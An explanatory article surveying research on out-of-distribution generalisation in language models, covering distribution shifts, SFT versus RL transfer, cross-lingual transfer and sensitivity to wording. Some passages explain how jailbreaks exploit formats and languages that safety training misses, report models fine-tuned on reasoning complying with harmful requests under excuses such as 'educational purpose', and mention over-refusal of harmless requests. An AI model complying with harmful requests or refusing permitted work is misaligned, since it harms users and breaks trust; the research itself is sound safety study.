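# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models and its relation to security-relevant failures

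## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a language model's training distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on inputs unlike its training data. It matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because people use them on more kinds of text than any developer could collect in advance. It also matters for security, because a model may work skilfully in an unfamiliar language or format yet comply there with a harmful request that it would refuse in ordinary English.

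A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The distribution at a given stage of training or use is the range of inputs the model receives and how often each kind occurs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those in a specified training dataset. The dataset needs to be specified because a modern language model is trained on several datasets.

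### Training in stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across a very broad collection of web pages, books and computer code in many languages. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use almost any text they can gather.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, often based on human preferences. Post-training data costs more than pretraining data because somebody has to write or generate the instructions, and a person or another program has to judge the answers.

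Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act within acceptable limits. Its data are narrower still, because developers must think of a kind of harmful request, produce examples of it and decide how the model should respond. A rare dialect or an odd document layout can end up in pretraining data by accident, but it gets into safety data mostly when someone adds it deliberately.

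### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. In symbols, x stands for an input, y for the correct output, and p(x, y) for the probability of meeting the two together. That probability splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) defines the task by describing which output is correct for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of natural language processing research, explains that a shift can change either factor or both.

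Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. An example is a program trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and then given tweets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, point out that the two genres express sentiment differently. The wording is new to the program, but what counts as a favourable opinion has not changed.

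Under label shift, the distribution of correct outputs, p(y), changes, while the distribution of texts within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a company might train a mail sorter when one message in ten is a complaint. After a product recall, half of the messages are complaints. Each complaint reads much as before, but the sorter will miss too many of them if its predictions still reflect the old rate.

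Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same words have a different correct answer. The 2022 review gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

The notation for these shifts is more consistent than their names, so it is safer to compare papers by formula. Li and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y), whereas *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for a change in p(y | x). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call a change in p(y | x) "semantic shift".

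A prompt can state the context. If the word "software" or "mascara" appears in the input, the two reviews are different inputs, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. But much of the context never reaches the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists the task rule, the prompt style, the tool interface and the safety policy among the things that can change after pretraining. If a developer tightens its policy on medical advice, an answer that was once acceptable becomes a mistake, even though the request is familiar and the old training data could not have reflected the change.

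### The generalisation gap

Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of data. Tamang and colleagues give the usual justification that, with enough examples, the average error on the sample approaches the true average error, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, this guarantee no longer holds. They conclude that the model will then perform poorly, which is too strong a claim for language models. Losing the guarantee does not tell us how much worse the model will perform, so researchers have to measure it.

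The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

gap = performance on familiar inputs − performance on unfamiliar inputs

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists the difference between a model's scores on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data as the "ID-OOD Performance Gap". The survey also reports that a higher ID score does not guarantee a higher OOD score. The relation between the two can be a straight line, a bent line or a V, depending on the task, the size of the model and the length of training. The gap needs to be read alongside the scores themselves, because a model that gets 30% right on both sets has a gap of zero but is of little use on either.

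### Familiar from pretraining, unfamiliar to safety training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that the classical picture of one training distribution and one test distribution is too coarse for a model trained in several stages. They give each stage k its own distribution D(k) and count an input x as out-of-distribution (OOD) for that stage if x is unlikely under D(k), for instance because its probability falls below a threshold τ(k). The same input can therefore be in-distribution for one stage and OOD for another.

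Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, where pretraining covered similar text but fine-tuning did not. If the model fails, it has the knowledge the task requires but has not followed the instruction, so the remedy is different from the one for missing knowledge. Wang and colleagues do not list safety training as a separate stage, but their definition applies to it unchanged. A harmful request in an unusual format may resemble much of the pretraining text but nothing in the safety data.

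Suppose testers give a model a set of harmless questions and a set of harmful requests, first in a common format and then in a new one.

| Invented figures | Common format | New format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 90% | 86% | 90 − 86 = 4 points |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 60% | 95 − 60 = 35 points |

The model complies with 5 in 100 harmful requests in the common format and 40 in 100 in the new one, with almost no loss of the skill that would make its answers useful. This is mismatched generalisation, in which the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. A tester who ran only the harmless questions would report that the model is robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns of a closely related error, in which a model looks robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data and then fails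 when the goals or the form of interaction change.

### Too little and too much

The fall from 95% to 60% is a case of under-generalisation, in which a trained behaviour fails to appear on inputs where it was meant to apply. In over-generalisation, a trained behaviour appears where it was not meant to apply. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". One model can have both faults, refusing too little in one format and too much in another.

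The refusal rate on harmful requests is a poor measure on its own, because a model that refused everything would score 100% in both columns, with a gap of zero. Testers also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests in the new format.

### Shifts that happen and shifts that somebody chooses

Many shifts are unintentional. Slang changes, people in another country start buying a product, or users paste in documents that developers didn't expect. Other shifts are caused by an adversary who looks for inputs on which the model fails. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, is usually an adversarial shift.

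Researchers long studied natural distribution shifts and adversarial attacks separately. Li and colleagues bring them under one definition by treating an attacker's altered texts as samples from a shifted distribution close to the original one. This is mathematically valid, but researchers still measure the two differently. For natural shifts, they compute ordinary scores such as accuracy on a fixed collection of text from the new domain. For attacks, they report how often the attack succeeds and how many queries it needs, using test inputs that depend on the attack method and often on the model under attack.

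The rarity of a failure is less reassuring when an attacker can choose the inputs. If one in a million ordinary messages uses some awkward format, failures on that format barely change the model's average failure rate, but an attacker who has found the format can use it in every message. The average over natural traffic therefore estimates how often ordinary users will encounter failures, and it can badly understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

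### Does text have a usable notion of distance?

There are good reasons to doubt that "in distribution" has a definite meaning for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of only 20 tokens, so almost every long prompt is absent from the training data, including prompts that any model handles easily. A threshold on raw probability is also a problem, because the probability of a sequence is a product of many numbers below one and shrinks as the text grows. A long, dull business letter can therefore be less probable than a short line of gibberish.

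Geometric tests have not given a better boundary. One traditional test counts a new point as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that in high dimensions almost every new point lies outside. In the idealised case of points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The paper reports a similar result for real images. Using just 30 of the 512 dimensions in a trained network's internal representation, at most 14% of test images fell inside the hull in any of three standard collections. Since such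 networks classify new images well, the paper concludes that the hull test does not indicate how well a model generalises.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the earlier paper's arithmetic but disputed its conclusion. The networks' last hidden layer had 128 dimensions, but 8 or even 4 were enough to preserve their accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images did lie inside the convex hull of the training images. A test image's closeness to training examples also tracked accuracy better than whether it fell inside the hull. The networks were small and both papers dealt with images, so neither settles the question for text. Together they do suggest that a graded measure of distance from the training data can be useful even if a sharp boundary is not.

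Language models pose a further difficulty because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the line between in- and out-of-distribution has become "blurry" for models trained on web-scale text. Many developers also keep their data private. The 2022 review uses the category "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume that the test data differ from the training data without checking, sometimes because they have no access to the data.

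In practice, researchers can name the reference data and use a measurable proxy for an input's distance from them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) knew the reference data because they trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. Misspelt words were therefore out of distribution almost by construction, and the researchers could control the degree of shift by changing the share of words they misspelt. Their proxy was the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. In one layer, this number rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than with clean text. Such signals can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

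For models already in use, the common proxy is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Because of the division by N, perplexity does not penalise long texts as plain probability does. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10 however long the text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes the pretraining data as its reference and uses perplexity as a proxy for distance from them. On its own this would be nearly circular, since it defines unfamiliar text as text to which the model assigns low probability. The paper therefore checks the proxy on OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data, and finds that perplexity correlates strongly with how often the short word sequences in a statement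 occur in those data. For models whose pretraining data are private, this correlation is still an assumption.

Text can also be close to the pretraining data as measured by perplexity while the model still processes it differently. Haller and colleagues translated statements into French and Spanish, which did not measurably raise perplexity. Yet the translations made true and false statements harder to tell apart using the model's internal activity, by more than the small change in perplexity would predict.

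Perplexity used in this way relates to the pretraining data, so a request in common, fluent prose can have low perplexity and still resemble nothing in the safety data. Measuring how far a request is from the safety data requires a sample of those data, and Wang and colleagues note that post-training data, too, are often only partly available. Without a sample, researchers can assume, for example, that a model's safety data were mostly in English, and test whether the model refuses less often in other languages. A drop in refusals would be consistent with the assumption, but it could also have other causes, such as the model's weaker grasp of those languages.

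## How far do useful skills carry over to new languages, tasks and formats?

Developers cannot collect examples of every kind of input, so much of a language model's usefulness depends on transfer, meaning that a skill learned on one kind of input also works on another. Without transfer, training an assistant to handle 50 tasks in 100 languages would require 5,000 separate sets of examples, and people able to write and grade each one.

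### Following instructions outside the training data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported an early sign of transfer in assistants. It describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built by post-training its language model GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked the outputs of earlier versions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then used reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward based on the rankings. The SFT data contained only about 13,000 prompts, mostly in English, with a tiny minority in code or other languages.

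The largest InstructGPT model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. Given a French request for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced a list of further story requests, while InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 could also do such tasks, but only with more careful prompting, so the knowledge of French came from pretraining. Post-training taught the model to carry out requests, and this behaviour generalised well beyond the English prompts used to teach it.

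The evidence was thin because Ouyang and colleagues showed only a few examples, with hand-picked prompts, and did not measure how often the model succeeded. InstructGPT often replied in English to a request in another language, and its explanation of the code was not quite right. Its tendency to follow instructions also extended to harmful ones. When told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

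### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study from the same year, tested more than 350 models on 16 collections of questions, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Most of the models had learned the task from the training examples in SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia that served as the reference. The other 15 collections drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, news stories, school textbooks and medical articles. These are natural shifts between sources, unlike small edits to wording, which can also change a model's answers.

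Almost every model scored lower on the unfamiliar collections. The drop was also predictable, because a fine-tuned model's score on SQuAD largely determined its average score elsewhere. Different architectures followed the same trend, size made little difference to it, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not lift models above it. To find exceptions, the researchers used a measure called effective robustness:

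effective robustness = actual score on unfamiliar data − score that the trend predicts from the familiar data

As a made-up example, suppose fully fine-tuned models that score 85 on SQuAD usually score 60 on other datasets. A model that scores 85 on SQuAD and 65 on the others then has an effective robustness of 5 points.

The models above the trend had received little or no fine-tuning on SQuAD. Some answered with no examples (zero-shot inference), and others saw a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The best in-context model scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, but did about as well on unfamiliar questions. Most of the extra accuracy from fine-tuning was therefore confined to questions like the training examples. For GPT-style models, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 also reduced effective robustness. A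 model's score on unfamiliar data can still rise when its effective robustness falls, because effective robustness only compares that score with the trend.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

Modern post-training usually combines SFT and RL, and researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which of them produces skills that transfer. The two methods have different objectives. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to input x. SFT takes a reference response y* and minimises

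−log π(y* | x)

so the model learns to make somebody else's answer more likely. RL instead maximises the average reward r(x, y) over the model's own responses, so a correct answer counts however the model reached it.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules could be changed. Both methods started from the same version of the model and used the same amount of computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

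Under the new rules, RL raised success in the text version of the card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In text navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. RL still needed some imitation training first. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model's responses rambled and contained nothing that the scoring procedure could reward.

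The pattern also appeared in ordinary tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, the model averaged 45.7 before this training. The average rose to 53.2 with RL but fell to 21.1 with SFT on worked solutions from a larger model.

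Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, because SFT moved the model's internal activity and word probabilities further from the original model's than RL did. Their measurements only partly support this. On the tests where the scores differed most, word probabilities did change more under SFT, but internal activity shifted almost as much under RL (36.9) as under SFT on worked solutions (38.2).

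Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the idea of drift more directly. They asked how much of its earlier ability a model loses while learning a new task, and found that the loss follows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the new model π, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log[ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. RL tends to keep it small because the model learns from responses it already had some chance of giving, whereas SFT can pull the model towards responses it would almost never have produced.

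A toy experiment separated the effects of the training method from those of the data. A small network learned to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning (RL). Separately, a model fine-tuned on the outputs of an RL-trained model kept its old skills about as well as the RL-trained model did. These results suggest that SFT's weakness lies in the data it usually uses, although keeping old skills is different from applying a new one widely.

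### Replies that changed the training data

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced the failure on changed rules to training prompts that never varied. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A model trained only on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the prompt replaced them with numbers. When the researchers kept the numbered instructions but scored the answers by the old words, the success rate returned to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had been identical in every training example.

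The remedy was to name the four moves with different random words in each example, so that the model had to read the instructions. This alone did not help with harder puzzles, which also required step-by-step reasoning in the training answers. The table gives success rates for one of the two models tested.

| Training | Original commands | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
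| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed prompts, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

The comparison with RL is less decisive than it looks in the table. RL was a weak baseline for the second model, reaching only 43% even on the original Sokoban puzzles. The step-by-step reasoning also came from a model that had been trained with RL on the task.

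Transfer also depends on how long a model is trained. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the poor transfer from mathematics by training for one pass through the data. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell early in training and later rose above their starting point. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding problems. Earlier studies with short training runs may have stopped while scores were still low.

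Transfer in these experiments also depended on the quality of the examples and the strength of the model. Training the same model on short human-written solutions with missing steps reduced its coding score to 20.4%, while training it on long reasoning traces from a simple arithmetic game raised the score to 43.8%, even though the game contains no code. Ren and colleagues infer that the model had learned procedures such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the mathematical traces that helped the larger one, and mostly produced longer answers.

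The same SFT on long mathematical reasoning also made all three models tested comply with harmful requests much more often. The increase was far smaller when the training data contained the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning. Phrases in which the model justified complying, such as a claim of educational purpose, appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated refusal as another obstacle. The models had been pretrained but not post-trained, so the experiment does not show how well dedicated safety training would have withstood this SFT.

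Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined whether earlier comparisons of RL and SFT had given both methods equal amounts of data. In their experiments, RL generated eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT normally used one correct solution. RL raised the average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem scored lower. SFT came close to RL's score when it used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It matched RL after the researchers added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, possibly because many of those still contained sound intermediate steps. The larger datasets also included more of the less common ways to solve a problem, which Hou and colleagues consider a reason for the better transfer.

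SFT overtook RL when 90% of this larger dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one. The result undermines the claim that imitation can only memorise, but it still depended on RL, which had produced the model that supplied most of the examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, also treats the gap as a data problem and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

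Across these studies, transfer depended more on the content of the training than on the training method itself. Varied instructions, worked reasoning, enough repetition and examples similar to the model's own answers all helped. RL provides some of these automatically. Most of the experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and tasks with checkable answers, so the effects may differ in size for the largest systems or for open-ended writing.

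### A case where reinforcement learning did not transfer

RL can also produce narrow skills. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In a typical question, someone leaves a room before an object is moved, and the model must say where that person will look for it. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets, and kept a fourth, OpenToM, only for testing.

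Accuracy on the trained datasets rose steeply. On FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that people join and leave, the original model scored 27.0% when prompted to reason step by step, and accuracy after training was 91.5%. But on OpenToM, the original model scored 59.2% and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Even changing the answer format removed the gain. The model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about the FANToM conversations did slightly worse than the original when it had to list the characters who knew a fact.

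A model can score well on an unseen level of difficulty by using a shortcut when the test shares its templates with the training data. The HiToM dataset contains questions about chains of belief, such as what Anna thinks that Ben thinks. A model trained on chains of up to three steps scored 94.2% on unseen four-step chains, but only 73.3% on one-step questions. Longer chains should be harder, and they mostly were for the original model. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained model had probably exploited regularities in the story templates, which may become more informative in longer chains. The study did not include SFT, so it cannot be used to rank the methods, and it provides little evidence about much larger models.

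### Transfer between languages

Some of the best evidence on current models comes from comparing languages, because researchers can translate a question without changing the task. In *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on mathematics, general academic questions and facts. As in the 2022 question-answering study, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy elsewhere. On each test, a linear fit using accuracy in the source language, usually English, explained more than 94% of the variation between models in accuracy in the other languages.

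This makes progress hard to read from raw scores. A model that improves in English will usually improve in Hindi as well, even if it is no better at carrying knowledge from one to the other. Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in each language. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t the average share in the others, they fit the line

t = m · s

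and call the slope m the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. A slope of 1 means equal performance. At 0.82, a question that the model always answers correctly in the source language gets a correct answer about 82% of the time in the others.

How well a model appears to transfer skills between languages can depend on the score used. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS answered 18.0% of translated factual questions correctly in its 20-billion-parameter version and 25.4% in its 120-billion-parameter version, but the slope was about 0.82 for both, so the larger model knew more but transferred no better. On academic questions, the gap between English and other languages was wider for the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 than for the smallest (6.4 points compared with 2.7), even though its slope was higher (0.77 compared with 0.58). The smallest version had a narrow gap because it did badly in every language.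 Transfer has clearly improved over time, and Bajpai and colleagues describe it as nearly solved on the mathematics and academic tests.

Those tests cover at most 28 non-English languages, and other work finds larger losses in languages with little text. *Left Behind* (2026) reports that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. In that study, the one model designed for broad language coverage did worst and answered in a related but wrong language. Luxembourgish should be an easier case, since it is close to well-resourced neighbouring languages and its speakers live in a highly multilingual society. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) still concludes that lasting performance in Luxembourgish requires work on the language itself.

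da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, isolated reading from writing. Five models from different laboratories read professionally translated articles in 18 languages, but the questions stayed the same and the answers were always in English. On the more complex questions, scores fell by 0.078 from an English average of 0.456, a loss of about 17%. Most of that loss already appeared in Portuguese, a well-resourced language, where the drop was 0.061.

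Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with an English reference. A model that reads the English article can repeat its wording, while one that reads a translation may give a correct answer in different words. The largest losses were on questions that ask for information stated directly in the text, which fits this explanation. But human judges also compared pairs of answers without knowing their origin, and when they had a preference, they chose the answer based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. All these figures concern ordinary skills, and separate tests are needed to show how far refusals carry over to other languages.

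### Why skills carry over

One proposed explanation is that a model represents the same meaning in similar ways across languages, so training in one language changes its behaviour in others. Bajpai and colleagues' factual test supports this, because models can often answer questions in one language that are drawn from Wikipedia pages existing only in another. The evidence is not conclusive, since the same facts may appear in translation elsewhere on the web. Bajpai and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity, which link uneven performance across languages to how closely the model's internal representations of them match and, in some cases, to processing that passes through English. Haller and colleagues' finding that translation blurs the internal difference between true and false statements also indicates that the sharing is incomplete.

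A second explanation is the breadth of pretraining, which fits several kinds of evidence. InstructGPT could extend instruction-following to French because GPT-3 had already learned French. Across the 16 less-resourced languages that da Silva and Eicher studied, those with more digital resources tended to have smaller losses (a rank correlation of −0.59). The relation is loose, since the loss was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, and a correlation across 16 languages cannot separate the amount of text from its quality or subject matter. Neither a non-Latin script nor the number of tokens needed to write a language was conclusively linked to the size of the loss. Ren and colleagues' controlled comparison of model sizes varied the whole pretrained model rather than the breadth of its data.

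Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changes to their parameters. The main evidence that this helps with unfamiliar data is the 2022 study, which found that in-context learning had high effective robustness. But models given no examples were also more robust than fine-tuned ones, so much of the benefit may come from leaving the pretrained model unchanged. Fine-tuning need not destroy the ability to take a rule from the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, a model trained with varied instructions used command names it had not seen before.

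## How much do a model's answers still depend on wording and format?

Models that can apply their skills to new languages and tasks can still get a familiar question wrong when a few words are misspelled or the layout changes. People barely notice many of these changes, so they help show whether a model responds only to a question's meaning or also to how it is presented. The changes also matter for testing because most benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, present each question in one wording.

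### Small changes to familiar questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. They used four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding puts spaces, line breaks or quotation marks before and after the prompt.
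- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing puts the question in other words.

An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the word-level changes most likely to alter meaning. Only five had removed something essential from the question, for instance by breaking up the phrase "greater than".

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows, for five of the eight models, the loss in percentage points from the most damaging change in each group.

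| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline loss of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved its accuracy, from 43.5% to 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss came from runs of extra spaces, and typos lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is far more than most people make, so typos in everyday use probably cause smaller losses.

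GPT-5 was the only model to lose more than about one point from paraphrasing. It ran with minimal reasoning, so it did little working before answering, and it scored below the much smaller Qwen3 32B even on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat its results as a lower bound on its performance. They also compared Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without step-by-step reasoning under three word-level changes. Reasoning raised accuracy but reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

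The small losses from paraphrasing may understate how much wording matters. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. People's own rewordings could vary more.

Some large drops in performance are weak evidence of poor reasoning. On a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken spacing from the altered problems into its code, which then failed to run even where the logic was sound.

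### Rankings and separators

Changes in wording can also alter which model looks best. Among the six open-weight models, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Many of these shifts were small, such as two neighbouring models swapping places, but padding the prompts with quotation marks or line breaks caused larger ones.

When a prompt contains worked examples, even the character that separates them can have a large effect on a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only this character, trying 30 options such as a line break, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could rank any of these three models first by choosing the separator.

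Larger models were not much more robust, since the gap was still 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with one separator and 33.0% with another, but its average was 69.3%, so most separators lowered its score far less than the worst one did.

Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism by asking Llama 3.1 8B to find one entry in a list. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on what separated the entries. Attention scores measure how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt, and those for the entry it needed were 25% higher with a line break as the separator than with a space. A poor separator apparently makes it harder for the model to find the relevant example.

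Stating the separator in one extra line of the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy across separators from 52.2% to 77.8% on a test of common-sense questions. Fine-tuning a smaller model on data with varied separators did not help, possibly because those data contained no prompts with worked examples.

### Separating difficulty from sensitivity to wording

A model can score 60% because it always gets the same 60% of questions right, or because its answers change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the wording. Then

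Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]

The first term measures how much the questions differ in their average score across wordings, which reflects how difficult they are for this model. The second is the variance in score across wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

In this made-up example, a model answers four questions in four wordings each.

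| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | |

The overall average is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Wording contributes (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.0625, and differences in difficulty account for the remaining 0.172. The brittleness score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or about 27%. The model would score 75% on a benchmark that used only wording A and 50% on one that used only wording B.

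In the experiments, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares are upper bounds that also include any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

A reliable model can still have a high brittleness score. Suppose the model in the example learns to answer question 4 in every wording. The model has improved, and only question 3 is still unstable, but brittleness rises to 57% because total variance falls to 0.109 while the part due to wording stays at 0.0625. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models now know enough to do similarly well on them, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity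 to wording.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The best evidence for newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model from a test panel failed it at least once. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture. Their correct answers can differ from the original's, so they match the original less closely than the rewordings in *Brittlebench* do.

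Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the single-try score is c/6. The consistency score for a prompt is the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

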